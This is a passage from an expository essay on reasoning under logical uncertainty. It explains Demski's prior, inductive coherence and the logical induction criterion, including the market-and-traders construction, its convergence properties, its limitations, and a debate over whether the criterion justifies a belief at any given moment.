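4. For each pair X and Y, go through the earlier sentences that both accept, for as long as their answers can be found in time. Let Q be the number of these sentences and F the share that are provable.
5. Score the pair by the length of X or by |F − P|√Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)), whichever is larger.
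6. For each Y, keep the X with the lowest score. Choose the candidate P for which the worst remaining score is lowest.

For a leading 1, a candidate probability of 0.5 differs from the observed share by about 0.2, so its score grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of finished cases, while the score for 0.301 stays small. A class made to fit one sentence would have no finished cases to contradict any candidate, but defining it takes a long program, and the score penalizes program length.

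This algorithm is too slow to be useful. It is also not designed to obey the laws of probability, even with unlimited time, so the probabilities it assigns to a sentence and its negation may not add up to 1.

### Relationships that outrun their proofs

In the same year, *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) addressed the laws of probability. Demski's prior has computable approximations that become coherent in the limit, but this alone is a weak guarantee. A program could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof, then switch to 1. If the theorem states what another program prints, the probability might become reasonable only after someone had run that other program.

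Inductive coherence requires more. Suppose a reasoner revises its probabilities every day, and a fast program lists sentences, one for each day. There are three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence on the list implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n settles down to some value.
- If three such lists are given and exactly one of the three nth sentences is provably true for every n, their probabilities on day n add up to nearly 1 when n is large.

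The third condition also covers lists of theorems, since a theorem and two contradictions form such a triple. For large n, a reasoner that satisfies it gives the nth theorem on any quickly written list a probability near 1 by day n, even if the proofs get longer so fast that it won't see them until long after day n. The condition extends from three lists to any fixed number of lists. For example, the four probabilities that the prime in position 10ⁿ ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 must add up to nearly 1 on day n for large n.

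But the probabilities don't have to be 1/4 each. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues give a similar example with pi, in which an inductively coherent reasoner need not assign a probability of 10 percent to the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ being a 7. They had one algorithm for inductive coherence, adapted from Demski's process, and another for learning frequencies, but did not yet know how to achieve both with one algorithm.

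### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, obtained both from a single condition about betting. The setting is a market that opens once a day:

- The reasoner posts a price for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 0.3.
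- A separate process slowly adds theorems to a pool. On day n, for instance, the pool might hold everything that has a proof of at most n characters.
- Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader is a program that decides each day how much to trade, depending on the prices so far. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many of the sentences will never be settled, so the traders' holdings need a value before anyone knows how the bets turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under each truth assignment consistent with the day's pool, the same worlds over which maximum entropy spreads probability. A trader exploits the market if the values of its net gains, taken over all days and all consistent assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market,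 and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof enters the pool on day 100, the trader's worst loss in any surviving assignment is $49.50, on day 99. From day 100 on, every share is worth a dollar in every surviving assignment, so the trader's gain grows by 50 cents a day forever, and the prices fail the criterion.

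A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the pool shows that A or B is true, but neither has a proof or a refutation. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10 in every surviving assignment. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

This criterion is weaker than the usual Dutch book requirement because it rules out only unlimited gains from a limited risk by a trader who works fast enough. A bookmaker who has computed the last digit of the trillionth prime can still profit once from someone who hasn't.

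### How to build one

Any reasoner could avoid losses to one known trader by posting prices at which that trader doesn't want to trade. The difficulty is to do this for infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues solve it in four steps:

1. **List the efficient traders.** Go through every combination of a program and a time limit that grows as a power of n. If the program has not produced a valid trade within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
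2. **Give each one a budget.** For each trader, make a version that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on. Each version makes the original trades, but scales them down or stops when some surviving assignment would show a larger loss.
3. **Combine them into one large trader.** The version of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and on day n only the first n traders take part. With these weights, all the budgets together amount to $2. If any one trader could gain without limit, the others could cancel only $2 of its weighted gain, so the large trader would also gain without limit.
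4. **Set prices that leave the large trader almost nothing to gain.** On day n, find prices at which its trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any truth assignment. Its total gain then always stays below $1.

So the large trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

To see why the prices in the fourth step exist, suppose that at a price of p dollars one trader wants to buy 4(0.5 − p) shares of a sentence and another wants to buy 12(0.1 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 20 cents the first buys 1.2 shares and the second sells 1.2, so their trades cancel. With many sentences, the number of shares traders want of one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed point theorem still guarantees prices at which the large trader buys only at a full dollar and sells only at zero, and so cannot gain. The program tries one list of fractions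 after another to find a close enough approximation to these prices.

The theorem requires the amounts a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always want to trade. If the amounts cannot jump, there must be a price in between at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader whose amounts change continuously in effect sees the prices only to a limited precision.

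### What the prices learn

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them.

If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. So every price must converge. Similar traders would gain if the limiting price of a theorem were below a dollar, or if the limiting prices of two incompatible sentences did not add up to the limiting price of "one or the other". A logical inductor is therefore coherent in the limit. This holds for any computable order of proofs, so a troll cannot make a price swing forever.

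Logical inductors also satisfy the conditions of inductive coherence. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input. Running the program proves each single case, but the runs take longer and longer. After some point, the inductor's price for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to a dollar by day n, long before the run ends. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had reason to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved claims before checking them, once he had verified enough earlier ones.

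Logical inductors therefore pass one of the tests that equal weights failed. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every case of it is a theorem, and a fast program can list the cases. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth case on day n then approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody has checked that case.

Frequencies work the same way. Suppose that a proportion p of the sentences on a quickly written list are provable, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. If the price of "this power begins with a 1" stayed at 1/9, a trader could buy shares at 11 cents that are worth 30 cents on average. If nine numbers in ten have a property and no efficient method can predict the exceptions, the price approaches 0.9. If the last digits of the primes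 in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are equally common and unpredictable, the price of each of the four possible digits approaches 1/4, the value that maximum entropy gave.

A good probability can look wrong for a long time on such a list. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't predict the digits should say 50 percent throughout. But if a block of a billion is true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, and the next block may reverse this. The proportion of true sentences therefore never settles. A more general theorem still gives 50 percent here, because it counts only subsequences spread out enough that the truth of each sentence is known before the next one comes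 up.

Sentences that the axioms leave open keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar. Because the sentence is true in some surviving assignment every day, the trader's possible gain would have no limit. The limiting probability is also at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes the sentence. Even infinitely many axioms, such as those of set theory, keep a positive probability of all being true together, provided they are consistent with the axioms already in use.

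The fair-coin distribution, by contrast, gave "everything is U" a probability of 0 from the start. But a logical inductor can't become certain of every true general statement by seeing its cases. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable, its probability would stay below 1 forever, whatever the probabilities of its cases. No computable method can avoid every failure of this kind, because none can satisfy the Gaifman condition for all of arithmetic.

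### What to believe today

These results guarantee little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days always leaves a logical inductor. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. One could also set the probability that the trillionth prime ends in 7 to 0.97 for the first million days. The criterion would still hold, because traders can gain only a limited amount in that time.

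Their own algorithm starts badly even without such interference. On the first day it considers only the first trader on its list, and it gives a price of 0 to every sentence the large trader doesn't trade. If the first few traders do nothing, "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation both have probability 0. A person who treats the two as atoms, and knows only that one negates the other, would at least assign 1/2 to each.

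There is also no general way to calculate how long the bad period lasts. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which the price would be within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were a theorem. A second program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was still too low after the named day. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence without a proof stays below some value less than a dollar. But no program can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so the first program cannot exist.

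The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set its prices, it tries lists of fractions and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded. To keep the traders within their budgets, it also has to work out which combinations are consistent with the pool, the task that made maximum entropy impractical for large pools. Logical induction does avoid one of maximum entropy's worst results. Its criterion doesn't require the prices on any given day to respect everything that follows from the pool by truth tables, so a logical inductor can remain unsure of a large circuit's output for a while after the pool describes every component.

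People also can't direct the algorithm towards a question they care about. In the comments on Yuan's post, Corfield objected that this leaves out how a mathematician comes to a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, which he considers one of the most interesting parts of the subject. In his example, someone has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 percent sure of it. Then they notice that for a height of zero it gives the correct area of a flat ring, as a correct formula must. If the probability that the formula is wrong but still passes this check is 10 percent, their confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent.

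Logical induction's prices would eventually reflect how often formulas that pass such checks turn out to be right, if there is a long enough list of similar cases, but it doesn't supply the 50 percent or the 10 percent. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent, and that a more principled account of single updates may exist.

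### Patterns that nobody can exploit

The case for logical induction rests on a different idea of what makes a belief unjustified. Under its criterion, a sequence of beliefs is flawed if someone with limited computing power could keep profiting by correcting it. Someone who assigns probability 1/9 to each claim that a number's leading digit is 1 claims no more than their pool of theorems supplies, but they lose money repeatedly.

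The logical induction criterion has a clear advantage over a list of rules. Garrabrant and colleagues collected a dozen properties that writers had wanted from a limited reasoner, including learning frequencies and coherence in the limit. They designed the criterion to secure only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and proved that the other ten follow.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors, defended the criterion in the same discussion. Suppose mathematicians can make creative leaps that lead to accurate judgements before anyone has a proof. If an efficient program can imitate this ability, that program is one of the traders, and the prices must become at least as accurate as its predictions. The same applies to analogies between two fields, if a program can list matching sentences that are usually true or false together. The mathematician Mike Shulman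 replied that probably few real analogies take this form.

The defence is convincing for methods, because someone who kept ignoring a pattern that a simple program could find would be reasoning badly, however neutral their starting point. It is less convincing for a single belief state, because the criterion applies only to the whole infinite sequence. A person with ten seconds and a fixed pool needs a probability now, and whatever probability they choose, some logical inductor would assign it today.

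The criterion also doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Someone who builds a logical inductor has to choose the traders' time limit and their order, which determines how much weight each pattern gets at first. If traders may use only time proportional to n, the prices don't have to reflect patterns that take longer to find. For theorems and refutable sentences, the effect of these choices disappears in the limit. For sentences that the axioms leave open, the limiting prices only have to be coherent and avoid 0 and 1, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer prices with greater entropy.
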